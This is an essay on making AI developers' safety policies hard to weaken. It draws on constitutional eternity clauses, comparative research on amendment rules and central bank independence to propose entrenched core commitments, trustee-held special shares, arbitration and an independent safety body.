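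Judges can also invoke higher principles to remove a safeguard. The Honduran constitution of 1982 barred presidents from serving again and made the ban unamendable. In 2015 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber set the ban aside, ruling that it conflicted with political rights, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. Bolivian voters refused to relax their country's term limit in a 2016 referendum, but the constitutional tribunal lifted it the next year, also citing political rights. In contrast, Colombia's constitutional court protected a term limit in 2010 by stopping a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. The judges' independence seems to have mattered more than the doctrine they used.

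Another objection is that founders may protect the wrong things, and an eternity clause makes those mistakes as hard to correct as good principles are to remove. The Corwin Amendment would have protected slavery, and the US Constitution did forbid any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the slave trade. Portugal's protected economic principle was merely a policy that later majorities no longer wanted.

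Recent cases also show how much the doctrine depends on the standing of the court. In 2022 Kenya's Supreme Court held that basic-structure review did not apply there. In October 2024 Mexico's governing coalition amended the constitution to bar legal challenges to amendments, much as India had in 1976. Days later, seven of the Supreme Court's 11 judges supported striking down parts of a judicial reform, one short of the number required. Voters then elected a new court under the reform. El Salvador's constitution made alternation in the presidency unamendable, but the legislature abolished term limits in July 2025, four years after its majority had replaced the constitutional judges.

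*The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, a study of the US amendment rule, argues that an amendment's success depends mainly on social acceptance rather than strict compliance with the text. The same is probably true of a ruling that strikes down an amendment. Even a respected court may struggle with gradual change. In *When the First Brick falls of the Fortress of Democracy*, Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai (2025) point out that the doctrine that lets courts strike down amendments was designed with revolutionary changes in mind, while democracies now tend to erode through small steps that look legal.

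### A short core for a safety policy

A company that wanted an eternity clause would first have to choose what to protect, and the Indian test is a useful guide. If Anthropic deleted one weapons threshold from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the rest would still work, and outsiders could see what was missing. If it stopped publishing risk assessments, outsiders could no longer tell whether it was applying any threshold. The best candidates are therefore the policy's purpose and the rules that let outsiders check the rest of the policy.

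| Candidate for the core | Why it should last | How a company could hollow it out |
|---|---|---|
| No release or wide internal use of a new frontier model before the company publishes a risk assessment | It is useful whichever dangers turn out to matter | Publish a few empty pages, or call a new model a minor update |
| An outside reviewer, whom management did not choose alone, sees the evidence behind the assessment | The company always has a reason to judge itself kindly | Withhold data, or allow too little time |
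| The charter's purpose clause continues to name a public benefit | It lets directors put safety ahead of profit | Keep the words and ignore them |
| Nobody can change these rules, or this one, by the ordinary procedure | It closes the loophole that Portugal used | Move the models to another company |

The core needs minimum content, such as a description of the model's dangerous capabilities, the safeguards in place and any disagreement by the reviewer. It should also limit exemptions, since a list of "minor updates" could grow as India's Ninth Schedule did. Whoever enforces it should measure each change against the original core, as a fixed baseline like the one in the EU–UK trade agreement.

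Detailed thresholds are poorly suited to unamendable clauses because they go out of date. Anthropic gave up its 2023 trigger for autonomous replication after a year and revised its automated-research threshold twice between April and July 2026. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each detailed threshold has a 10% chance per year of becoming harmful or pointless, each principle in a short core has a 2% chance, and all these risks are independent. After five years, the chance that ten locked thresholds are all still sound is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For three locked principles, it is 0.98^15, or about 74%. The number of clauses and their level of detail both make a large difference.

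The original commitment to pause is a harder case. Anthropic once called it perhaps the most notable part of the RSP, so a reviewer as free as an Indian judge might have held that the February 2026 rewrite replaced the policy instead of amending it. Another could have pointed to the published Risk Reports and outside reviews and held that the core was intact. A company should avoid that uncertainty by listing its core explicitly. The commitment to pause should probably stay off the list because its value is still disputed. A weaker form of entrenchment, such as double passage, suits it better.

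### Who could act as the court

Roznai's theory requires a source of authority above the body that makes the change. Anthropic's board both approves and amends the RSP, so no higher mandate limits what it may delete. If the stockholders put the core into the charter, the board's power over the rest of the policy would be delegated, and any board decision that contradicted the core would be invalid. Someone would still have to rule on whether a particular decision contradicted it.

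Trustees know the company and can act quickly. But they may also hold a veto over changes, and if they elect the directors, they would be reviewing the work of people they chose. It would be better to let trustees decide whether to consent to a change to the core, and have someone else settle disputes about whether a change affects the core.

The company and the trustees could agree on an arbitrator with technical knowledge to review amendments to the safety policy. The arbitrator could examine dangerous information in private and decide within weeks. Delaware law does not allow a charter to shut the state's courts out of disputes about a company's internal affairs, so the parties would have to agree to arbitration in a separate contract. That contract should give the trustees money to bring a case, and should not let the company alone choose or pay the arbitrator.

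Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, is more independent than any arbitrator and can issue binding orders. A judge there could easily decide whether the company published a risk assessment before releasing a model. The judge would probably be less willing to decide whether the assessment was good enough, since Delaware courts generally defer to directors who are informed and have no personal stake in a decision.

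The court also cannot act until somebody sues. Stockholders can enforce the charter, but members of the public whom a model might harm generally cannot. In a listed public benefit corporation, investors who together hold shares worth $2 million can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. A safety charity could buy that many shares, but courts would still defer to the directors.

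A state attorney general represents the public and does not need to own shares to act. Attorneys general supervise charities, which gives them some authority over OpenAI, because a non-profit foundation controls it, but not over an ordinary business corporation. Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect, the attorneys general of California and New York will both be able to seek penalties from developers that break their own published frameworks. But a company can avoid the penalty by changing its framework first. Attorneys general could protect safety policies much more effectively if the law also forbade companies to remove a short list of core commitments.

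For a company acting without such a law, the most workable arrangement is probably to give trustees the right to consent, have an arbitrator decide what counts as a change to the core, and rely on the Court of Chancery to enforce the result. As in the German eavesdropping case, the arbitrator need not strike down every doubtful change. For example, if the board adopted a fast route for emergency releases, the arbitrator could uphold it on condition that the company first publishes a short risk assessment.

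### A share that can refuse

Delaware law lets a company's board and stockholders amend the charter in any lawful way. A charter clause written to be permanently unamendable would therefore invite a challenge, and a court might well refuse to enforce it. The nearest reliable substitute is a class vote, in which the holders of one type of share vote separately and can block an amendment on their own.

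A company could issue a single special share to a group of trustees and provide in its charter that no change to the core takes effect without their approval as holders of that share. The trustees could then block a change even if every other stockholder voted for it. Anthropic already has a special share of this general kind, which its trust uses to elect directors.

Delaware law partly closes the loophole of repealing a protection first and then changing what it protected. If an amendment would adversely change the special rights of a class of shares, that class gets a separate vote on it. The other stockholders therefore cannot remove the class's veto on their own.

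They might instead merge the company into another one whose charter has no such share. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a class of stockholders could vote on a merger that would wipe out their rights, because the charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, where the charter lacked those words, the Court of Chancery refused the class a vote. A careful drafter would include that wording and extend the veto to selling the company's models and dissolving the company.

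Unlike an eternity clause, a special share allows changes if the trustees who hold it agree. That makes the trustees a target for pressure, so the charter should forbid them to sell the share or accept payment for their consent. The protection also depends on the quality of the procedure for appointing their successors.

The trustees' power to agree to changes is also useful when a principle turns out to be wrong. Suppose researchers discover that even a heavily redacted risk assessment helps attackers find a model's weaknesses. Under a true eternity clause, the company would have to keep publishing, stop releasing models or break its own rule. With a special share, the trustees could let it send the full assessment to a government institute and publish only the conclusions.

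## Whether hard amendment rules actually prevent change

Supermajorities, delays and vetoes are worth their drawbacks only if they stop changes that would otherwise happen. Political scientists have compared countries to test this, and they still disagree.

### Scoring an amendment rule

In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, Lutz (1994) studied every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He scored the difficulty of each amendment procedure and compared that score with the constitution's length and its amendment rate, the average number of amendments a year. Longer constitutions were amended more often, and those with harder procedures less often.

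A long constitution can change more often than a short one even if it is harder to amend. Suppose every 1,000 words of a constitution lead to one proposed amendment every ten years. A 5,000-word constitution then gets 0.5 proposals a year, and a mild rule that lets 80% of them through produces 0.4 amendments a year. A 50,000-word constitution gets 5 proposals a year, and a strict rule that lets 20% through produces one amendment a year, two and a half times as many. Most amendments also add words, which leaves more text to amend later.

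American state constitutions fit this pattern. States have amended their current constitutions around 7,000 times, according to the Brennan Center's *Constitutional Amendment Processes in the 50 States*. That is about 140 amendments per state, compared with 27 for the US Constitution. But state constitutions are generally longer and easier to amend, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of easier amendment rules.

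Other scholars have built their own indices of difficulty, which often disagree. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, compared several and found only three pairs with a correlation above 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

One of the most complete indices comes from Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, which builds on his theory of veto players. He adds up the share of votes that a change needs in each elected body and in any referendum. Greece requires three-fifths of one parliament and half of the next, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.10. Germany requires two-thirds of both chambers. Tsebelis counts the second chamber as only a partial extra hurdle because the parties' shares of the two chambers are fairly similar, and Germany scores 0.86.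 That is slightly below the average of 0.88 for the 94 democracies he covers. Yet Germany is in the hardest group in an index by the political scientist Arend Lijphart, as the legal scholar Richard Albert notes in *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*

In a later chapter, *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, Tsebelis compares his index with others, including those of Lijphart, Lutz, Astrid Lorenz, Rasch and Congleton, and Anckar and Karvonen.

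| Index | What it mainly measures | Correlation with Tsebelis's index | Countries in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch and Congleton | Breadth of agreement and number of veto players | 0.78 | 17 |
| Lutz | Size of the required majorities | 0.62 | 23 |
| Lorenz | Majorities combined with the number of voting bodies | 0.59 | 34 |
| Lijphart | Size of the required majority, in four classes | 0.23 | 26 |
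| Anckar and Karvonen | Which bodies take part | 0.16 | 52 |

The indices disagree partly because constitution-makers tend to use one kind of hurdle in place of another. Among countries where a single body approves amendments, 89% require a majority of at least two-thirds, compared with only 52% of those where three bodies must approve. Bulgaria requires three-quarters of one chamber, while Denmark requires simple majorities in three votes. An index based only on the size of the majority will rank Bulgaria as much harder to amend, while one based on the number of approvals will rank Denmark as harder.

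Tsebelis's index is careful, but some of its values are guesses. It adds 0.5 if an election must fall between two simple-majority votes, but only 0.01 if the same parliament must vote twice. Tsebelis therefore assumes, without testing it, that a second vote by the same people makes almost no difference. A company whose board must approve any loosening of its safety policy twice, three months apart, would score barely higher than one whose board votes once.

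### Rule or habit

Ginsburg and Melton argue that formal rules matter less than amendment culture, which they define as shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, regardless of the particular amendment. Two countries with identical procedures could have very different amendment rates if one treats its constitution as nearly sacred.

No survey measured these attitudes across countries, so Ginsburg and Melton used a proxy, the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution. They gave a country's first constitution a value of zero. They ran a regression on 790 past and present constitutions to estimate how each factor relates to the amendment rate when the others stay the same. The factors included the required majority, the number of bodies that propose and approve amendments, judicial review, and the constitution's length and age.

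The past amendment rate predicted the current one, but the procedural rules had no statistically significant effect, so chance could explain their apparent influence. In some estimates, constitutions that required larger majorities, or votes in more than one session, actually had higher amendment rates. These hurdles are unlikely to cause amendments, so the result probably reflects something else about the countries that adopt them.

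In *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, Tsebelis objects to explaining amendment rates by a country's lasting attitude toward amendment. He sees no reason why decisions under an old constitution should determine those under a new one. He also finds that most countries that replaced one democratic constitution with another kept an equally strict amendment rule. A low amendment rate under both constitutions may therefore come from the shared rule instead.

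His statistical objection is that including the past amendment rate in the regression can hide the effect of the rules. He generated artificial data in which one procedural rule and the past rate each had a true effect of 0.8. With 100 cases, the regression estimated the rule's effect at 0.10 and the past rate's at 0.98. This simulation proves that the method can miss a real effect of that size, but not that it did so in Ginsburg and Melton's data.

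Tsebelis then ran his own test on democracies alone, because dictators can ignore their constitutions. Across 94 countries, where amendment difficulty was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher, the amendment rate was on average about a third of a standard deviation lower. This relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Squaring the coefficient of −0.335 gives 0.11, so differences in the rules account for only about a ninth of the variation in amendment rates between countries.

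In his later estimates for 103 democracies, the predicted share of years with at least one amendment is 0.506 − 0.284 × difficulty. This is about one year in four for a country with average amendment difficulty. Adding a referendum requirement raises the difficulty score by 0.5 and lowers the prediction to about one year in nine.

Tsebelis also expects amendment rates to vary more among countries with easy rules, because easy rules permit amendments without requiring them, while hard rules make them uniformly rare. He asked experts on each country to rate the importance of its amendments, and the pattern was strongest for the most fundamental ones. He estimates that requiring a referendum cuts the variance between countries in the rate of fundamental amendments by a factor of about 17. For all amendments, the factor is about 1.6 and could be due to chance. Part of the result for fundamental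 amendments is probably arithmetic, since rates cannot fall below zero and countries with very few such amendments will cluster near zero.

At a company, too, a hard amendment rule would probably make fundamental loosening of safety policies rare, whereas an easy rule would leave the outcome to whoever is in charge. The average effect of hard rules across countries understates their effect when somebody badly wants a change.

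None of these studies can show that the rules cause the difference, because countries choose their own rules. Delaney (2020), in *Constitutional Amendments from Design to Culture*, asks whether politicians who expect to stay in power might choose an easy amendment rule. Frequent amendments would then be partly due to one party's dominance, and the data would exaggerate the rule's effect. Conversely, founders who expect strong pressure for change may choose a hard rule to resist it, and if the pressure continues, the rule will look weaker than it is.

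A more basic flaw in the measure of culture is that it uses past amendments to explain later ones. A country that amended its last constitution often may have a relaxed attitude to amendment, but it may also have had an easy rule, a badly drafted text or a long political crisis. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, add that causation can run in both directions, since frequent amendment may lead people to regard it as normal. They think culture matters a great deal but cannot be measured.

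In *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, Tarabar and Young (2021) tried to measure amendment culture separately, using surveys of national attitudes and up to 128 periods of constitutional history in 54 countries. More individualistic countries amended more often, and countries less comfortable with uncertainty amended less. Once the regression included these attitudes, the past amendment rate was no longer statistically significant. Tsebelis doubts that the surveys measure what they are supposed to. He expected individualistic countries to have lower income taxes, but in a sample of 28 democracies they had higher ones.

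Two examples from Contiades and Fotiadou are more persuasive than the regressions. In Britain, Parliament can change the constitution by simple majority, but politicians often hold back because they think they should. In Greece, a general election must fall between the two parliamentary votes on an amendment. The constitution's drafters meant this to give the people a larger role, but Greeks usually vote on other matters, so the election mainly lengthens the process. In both countries, the effect of the amendment rule depends partly on political habits.

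### How long constitutions last

A hard rule may prevent amendments and still fail to preserve the constitution, because people who cannot amend it may replace it. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, put the average lifespan at 17 years for all countries since 1789.

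Researchers have found that constitutions last longer if they are flexible, detailed and inclusive. A constitution is flexible if people can adjust it through amendment or judicial interpretation. It is inclusive if many people took part in adopting it, for example through an elected assembly or a referendum, and have a say in political life afterwards. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* likewise links a long life to judicial review and a fairly low threshold for amendment. The US Constitution is an exception, having survived for more than two centuries with a short text and a very demanding amendment procedure.

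The finding that flexible constitutions last longer is less secure than it looks. Tsebelis explains that the index Elkins and his colleagues developed combined the formal amendment procedure with how often countries amended their constitutions. Politicians who value a constitution may amend it instead of replacing it, which will make it appear both flexible and durable. It may then have survived more because of their loyalty than because of its amendment rule.

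Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows why flexibility alone is not enough to preserve a policy. The RSP was easy to amend, but the board still rewrote the whole text in February 2026. Easy amendment can let a company fix a faulty definition without replacing the policy, but it does little when the people in charge no longer agree with the policy's central promise.

### Change through other channels

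When people cannot amend a constitution, they may still change what it means in practice. The legal scholar David Strauss has even written of "the irrelevance of constitutional amendments" in the United States. In 1924, for example, Congress proposed an amendment to let it regulate child labour, after the Supreme Court had struck down federal laws on the subject. Too few states ratified it, but the court upheld a federal ban in 1941 anyway. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equality between the sexes, also failed to win enough states by its deadline. By then the court had begun to strike down many laws that treated men and women differently.

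Albert describes the US Constitution as constructively unamendable, meaning that amending it is possible in law but not in practice. Americans have tried to amend it about 12,000 times and succeeded 27 times. Any 13 of the 50 states can block a proposal, and the two main parties seldom cooperate. Albert argues that judges, legislators and presidents now make changes that might once have required an amendment.

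The formal rule alone cannot explain why Americans now rarely amend the Constitution. During the Progressive Era, in the early twentieth century, they amended it four times in less than a decade under the same rule. Some observers worried that it had become too easy to change, and members of Congress proposed making the procedure harder. Ginsburg and Melton's proxy for amendment culture, the rate at which a country amended its previous constitution, can't explain the difference either. It has been zero throughout the life of the current Constitution because Americans never amended the Articles of Confederation. Party divisions explain more, although the growth from 13 states to 50 has also made agreement harder to reach.

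Jackson thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of amending the Constitution (*The (Myth of Un)amendability of the US Constitution*, 2015). Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both houses, as proposing an amendment does, and she suggests that the low amendment rate may partly reflect emotional or ideological opposition to amending the text. The comparison with vetoes covers only half of the procedure, since an override does not need the states' approval. But Jackson and Albert agree that a belief in the Constitution's unamendability can be self-fulfilling, because few people will campaign for a change they think impossible.

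Informal change has limits. Griffin (2023), in *Why Amendment "Difficulty" Matters*, writes that almost all Republicans before the Civil War believed the federal government had no power to abolish slavery within a state. They were reluctant to amend the Constitution, but during the war they concluded that only an amendment could guarantee slavery's end. A specific, widely accepted limit like this one is harder to reinterpret than the broad questions in Strauss's examples, which judges could answer differently over time.

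Informal change can also cause lasting disputes about its legitimacy. In the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal greatly expanded the federal government's role in the economy without a constitutional amendment. Griffin argues that many conservatives never accepted this, partly because they believed that only an amendment could authorise such a change. An amendment would have been harder to obtain, but it would have given opponents less ground to dispute the change.

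Companies can also change a policy's effect without amending it. If a board cannot lower a capability threshold, management can choose a narrower test for it or interpret an ambiguous result generously. The pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic makes such choices tempting. Outsiders are less likely to notice these decisions than an amendment, which produces a new version of the text. A company that makes its policy harder to amend therefore also needs an independent check on how staff interpret it.

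### Routine or grave

The evidence from countries suggests that a demanding amendment rule probably reduces the number of changes a company makes, particularly important ones, but how people at the company regard revision may matter at least as much. Directors who see each loosening as a serious step may demand strong reasons even when a simple majority is enough, while those who see it as routine may approve it with little discussion. Trustees who also see it as routine will seldom refuse.

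Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) far more often after the February 2026 rewrite than before it, although the board's power to amend the policy had barely changed. Neither the amendment rule nor the earlier rate of revision would have predicted this. One company over three years is a tiny sample, and several of the later revisions were improvements, but a young company's habits are less settled than those of an old democracy.

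Frequent revisions can hide a serious loosening even if most of them are harmless, because outsiders who see a new version every few weeks may stop reading the changelog closely. But if a company treated every revision as grave, its staff would put off correcting faulty definitions, or work around them without changing the text.

At Anthropic, Karnofsky treated the RSP as a living document that the company expected to keep revising, while many readers took its commitment to pause as binding. The first version supported both views because it let the board make changes but mentioned substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency.

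The misunderstanding affected how people judged the February 2026 rewrite. Those who expected regular revision thought Anthropic had updated an early policy in light of experience, while those who had relied on the commitment to pause thought it had broken a promise. A company can prevent some of this misunderstanding by labelling each commitment, when it first publishes it, as either a provisional estimate it expects to revise or a promise others may rely on.

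## Central bank independence and the case for delegating safety decisions

Someone has to apply a safety policy to each new model, however hard the policy is to amend. A company could give those decisions to a body that does not take orders from management. Many governments similarly let a central bank set interest rates without asking ministers. Economists have a precise theory of why a government might want to give up that power.

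### A good plan that its author will abandon

The theory of central bank independence starts from time inconsistency, the problem that people who make a plan may later want to drop it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing. They build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. A law against building there would have prevented the expense.

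Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, society gains most if everyone may copy it, but if a government allowed this, people would soon invent less.

The problem in these examples arises because people act today on what they expect the government to do later. When the later moment arrives, those actions are in the past, so the government has no reason to consider its influence on them. This happens even though the government is neither selfish nor short-sighted. Because the problem arises even in a society whose members all have the same tastes, as Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, electing better leaders does not solve it.

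### Inflation without extra output

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, worked out what this means for inflation. In the usual textbook version of their model, a policymaker tries to minimise the loss

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − y\* − k)².

Here π is inflation, y is output and y\* is its normal level. The policymaker would like output to exceed normal by k, and λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Output follows

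y = y\* + b(π − πᵉ),

where πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages, and b measures how strongly output responds to a surprise. Unexpected inflation raises output because it makes labour cheaper than workers and employers had planned.

The policymaker chooses π after people have formed their expectations. Substituting the second equation into the first and setting the derivative to zero gives

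π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0, or π = (λb²πᵉ + λbk) / (1 + λb²).

People understand the policymaker's aims, so they expect the inflation that this formula produces. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives π = λbk, which is called the inflation bias. This inflation surprises nobody, so it doesn't raise output above y\*.

Suppose λ is 0.5, b is 1 and k is 4. If people expect no inflation, the policymaker chooses 1.33% inflation. If they then expect 1.33%, it chooses 1.78%. The process stops at 2%, where expected and actual inflation are equal.

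| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output relative to normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0% | 1.33% | +1.33 | 2.67 |
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 6.00 |
| 2% | 0% | −2 | 9.00 |

Breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces the loss from 4 to 2.67, but only while people still believe the promise. Once they expect 2% inflation, the loss is 6. Cutting inflation to zero at that point causes a recession and raises the loss to 9.

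A good reputation can partly replace a binding rule. Suppose breaking the promise makes people expect 2% inflation for one period. The policymaker gains 1.33 now and loses 2 later, so it keeps the promise if it weights the next period at least two-thirds as much as this one. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), reputation lowers inflation only part of the way to the level a binding rule would achieve, and by less when the policymaker discounts the future heavily. An AI company that believes the next six months will decide who leads the industry also discounts the future heavily.

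### A banker who cares less about output

To reduce inflation bias, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that the government appoint a central banker who puts less weight on output than society does, and leave monetary policy decisions to them. If the banker's weight is λ′ and society's is λ, the inflation bias falls from λbk to λ′bk.

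The drawback is that a banker with a small λ′ does little to cushion a recession when an unforeseen shock hits the economy. If we add a shock ε to the output equation, which the banker sees only after people have agreed on wages, output departs from normal by ε / (1 + λ′b²). The table continues the example with a shock that would cut output by 3 if the banker did nothing. The last column shows the loss, calculated with society's own weight of 0.5, for shocks with a standard deviation of 3.

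| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Fall in output after the shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as society's | 2.0% | 2.00 | 7.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.73 | 5.98 |
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 6.25 |

Rogoff showed that society does best with a banker who is more conservative than it is, but who still gives output some weight.

Susanne Lohmann improved on this in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) by letting the government override the banker if it accepts an added loss. With the banker whose weight is 0.1, overriding would save the government 0.85 units of loss in a period without a shock, 2.41 after the shock of 3, and 4.77 after a shock twice as large. If the override itself adds 3 units of loss, the government will leave the banker alone in the first two cases. In the third, the banker raises inflation from 0.95% to 1.47%, just enough to remove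 the government's reason to override, so the government never has to use its power. (This assumes that such shocks are too rare to affect what people expect.) New Zealand's central bank law of 1989 similarly let ministers set aside the price stability goal for up to 12 months, but only by a public order.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. The correlation between independence and average inflation was about −0.8. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged around 3% inflation, while New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged around 8%. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation appeared to come without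 a trade-off.

Adam Posen disputed that central bank independence causes low inflation. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he argued that the financial sector dislikes inflation, and that countries where it is politically strong get both an independent central bank and low inflation. Once he allowed for the sector's political strength, independence no longer predicted inflation. In other work he found that countries with independent central banks did not lose less output when they brought inflation down. They should have lost less if independence had made people believe the banks' promises.

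Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron reached a similar conclusion with a larger sample in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997). Across 62 countries, openness to trade and the government's need for revenue helped explain inflation after 1973, while central bank independence explained little.

Those studies mostly gave each country a single score. Newer indices track the law year by year, so researchers can compare a country with itself before and after a reform. Davide Romelli's index covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and records 370 reforms, including a renewed movement towards independence since 2016. *More Effective than We Thought* (Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, 2020) used yearly data on 118 developing countries and found lower inflation where the law gave central banks more independence. This is better evidence than a comparison of 16 countries, but a government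 that makes its central bank independent has often already decided to fight inflation. Independence probably helps somewhat, and most where powerful groups want it to work.

### The Federal Reserve under pressure

The United States is now testing how well the law protects its central bank, the Federal Reserve, from a president who wants lower interest rates. The Federal Reserve's seven governors have staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause", which the law does not define.

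In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before taking office. Cook denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her. No president had tried to remove a governor before in the bank's 113-year history (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). Cook sued, and the lower courts kept her in her post.

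On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, overturning a 91-year-old precedent. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it made an exception for the Federal Reserve by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the exception rests largely on history, since the First and Second Banks of the United States had also been shielded from politics. Under the ruling, courts may review a governor's removal and keep the governor in office during the review. The president must also give notice and a chance to answer the charges, which Cook had not received.

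The majority left open the meaning of "cause", the most important word in the case. It rejected the government's definition as too lenient and Cook's as too strict, and required only a "substantial threshold". Chief Justice Roberts added in a footnote that nothing prevented the president from "trying again" with a proper procedure (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*).

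In October Trump did so by setting up a three-member committee of inquiry made up of his chief economic adviser, his choice to lead the federal employment discrimination agency and his pick for labour secretary. Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, and on 17 November she refused to appear (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*). The White House has set the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing'* (2026).

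Trump also tried to change policy through appointments. When Kevin Warsh took over as chair in May, Trump said he would not have chosen Warsh unless he was confident Warsh would lower rates. In September the Fed voted unanimously to raise them. Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026) attributes Warsh's firmness to persistent inflation and to financial markets' doubts about his independence. That fits Posen's view that a central bank needs powerful supporters as well as a good statute.

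By mid-November the law had kept Cook in office for almost 15 months, but the Supreme Court had decided the case by a single vote, mainly on procedural grounds. Congress could also repeal the for-cause protection by ordinary legislation.

### From inflation to catastrophic risk

The inflation model can be translated for an AI developer term by term.

| Term | In monetary policy | At an AI developer |
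|---|---|---|
| π | Inflation | Risk beyond what the published safety policy allows |
| πᵉ | The inflation people plan for | The excess risk outsiders plan for |
| π − πᵉ | Surprise inflation | An unexpected loosening, such as a release with weaker safeguards than promised |
| y − y\* | Extra output | Extra revenue or a longer lead over rivals |
| b | How much output a surprise brings | How much revenue or lead a surprise brings |
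| k | How far above normal the government wants output | How far the company's commercial aims exceed what its policy allows it to reach |
| λ | Weight on output | Management's weight on commercial success relative to safety |
| ε | An economic shock | An emergency or discovery that changes the value of a release |
| λbk | Inflation that brings no output | Risk that brings no lasting advantage |

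The people deceived are those who act on the promise before the company has to keep it. Legislators may leave a danger to voluntary policies, researchers may take a job at the company, and a rival may delay its own release. They can be misled even if the company meant what it wrote, as readers who thought Anthropic's commitment to pause was binding discovered in February 2026.

After a few such surprises, outsiders stop relying on promises. Legislators write stricter rules, and rivals no longer hold back. The company then takes more risk than it promised without gaining the freedom or the lead it wanted. If it then behaves well, it bears the cost of its safeguards but gains little trust, like a policymaker who causes a recession by fighting inflation that everyone expects.

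The case for delegation is weaker for an AI company than for the government in Kydland and Prescott's model. In the model, only unexpected inflation raises output, but a company can profit from weaker safeguards even if everyone expects them, because they cost less and take less time to build. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on outsiders, whereas the government in the model wants what society wants. So a company has a selfish reason to delegate safety decisions only if it gains more from being trusted than from weakening its safeguards. Outsiders have a stronger reason to demand that it delegate them.

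### A safety body with its own powers

If a developer sets up a safety body, someone outside that body should set its goal. The charter could, for example, forbid the company to release a model that raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a stated amount. The body would choose how to meet that goal but could not change it. Economists call this instrument independence, as opposed to goal independence. The fixed goal gives outsiders a standard for judging the body's work.

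A central bank can set its interest rate without a minister's signature. The safety body would need the power to delay a release, restrict a model's use inside the company and order tests, all without management's consent. It would also need direct access to models and raw results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

The five members could each serve a single five-year term, with one seat opening each year. Even a chief executive who controlled every appointment would need three years to replace a majority. The Federal Reserve's 14-year terms protect governors better, but they would be too long in a field where expertise becomes outdated quickly. Trustees such as Anthropic's, rather than the chief executive, could make the appointments.

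The Cook case suggests that the removal clause should list the causes for removal and state whether they include conduct before the appointment, a point on which American judges have disagreed. It also suggests that an arbitrator whom management did not choose should hear the charges, and that the member should stay in office until the arbitrator decides.

The Federal Reserve pays its expenses out of its own earnings, so Congress cannot pressure it through the annual budget. An AI company's safety body has no earnings, but the company could promise it a fixed share of computing power and research spending for three years at a time. If the share is 1% and the company doubles its computing power, the body can run twice as many tests.

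Like Rogoff's central banker, such a body would probably be stricter than society would wish in an emergency. During an epidemic, for instance, it might hold back a model that could speed up vaccine design. Lohmann's remedy would let the company's board override the body for one model and a limited period, but the board would have to face a substantial penalty for doing so. Having to publish its reasons may do little to deter the board when rivals are loosening their policies too, so the directors and executives might also have to forfeit that year's share awards.

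If the board could easily override the body, members would give way in advance, which would weaken the body even if the board never used its power. A record without overrides therefore wouldn't prove independence. Outsiders could learn more from published votes. For example, in October 2026 Cook and Beth Hammack, the president of a regional reserve bank, openly dissented in favour of a rate rise six days before the midterm elections (Gioino 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*).

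If Posen is right, the body will also need allies who lose something when it is weakened. These could include insurers that cover the company's liabilities and large customers that would suffer from an accident.

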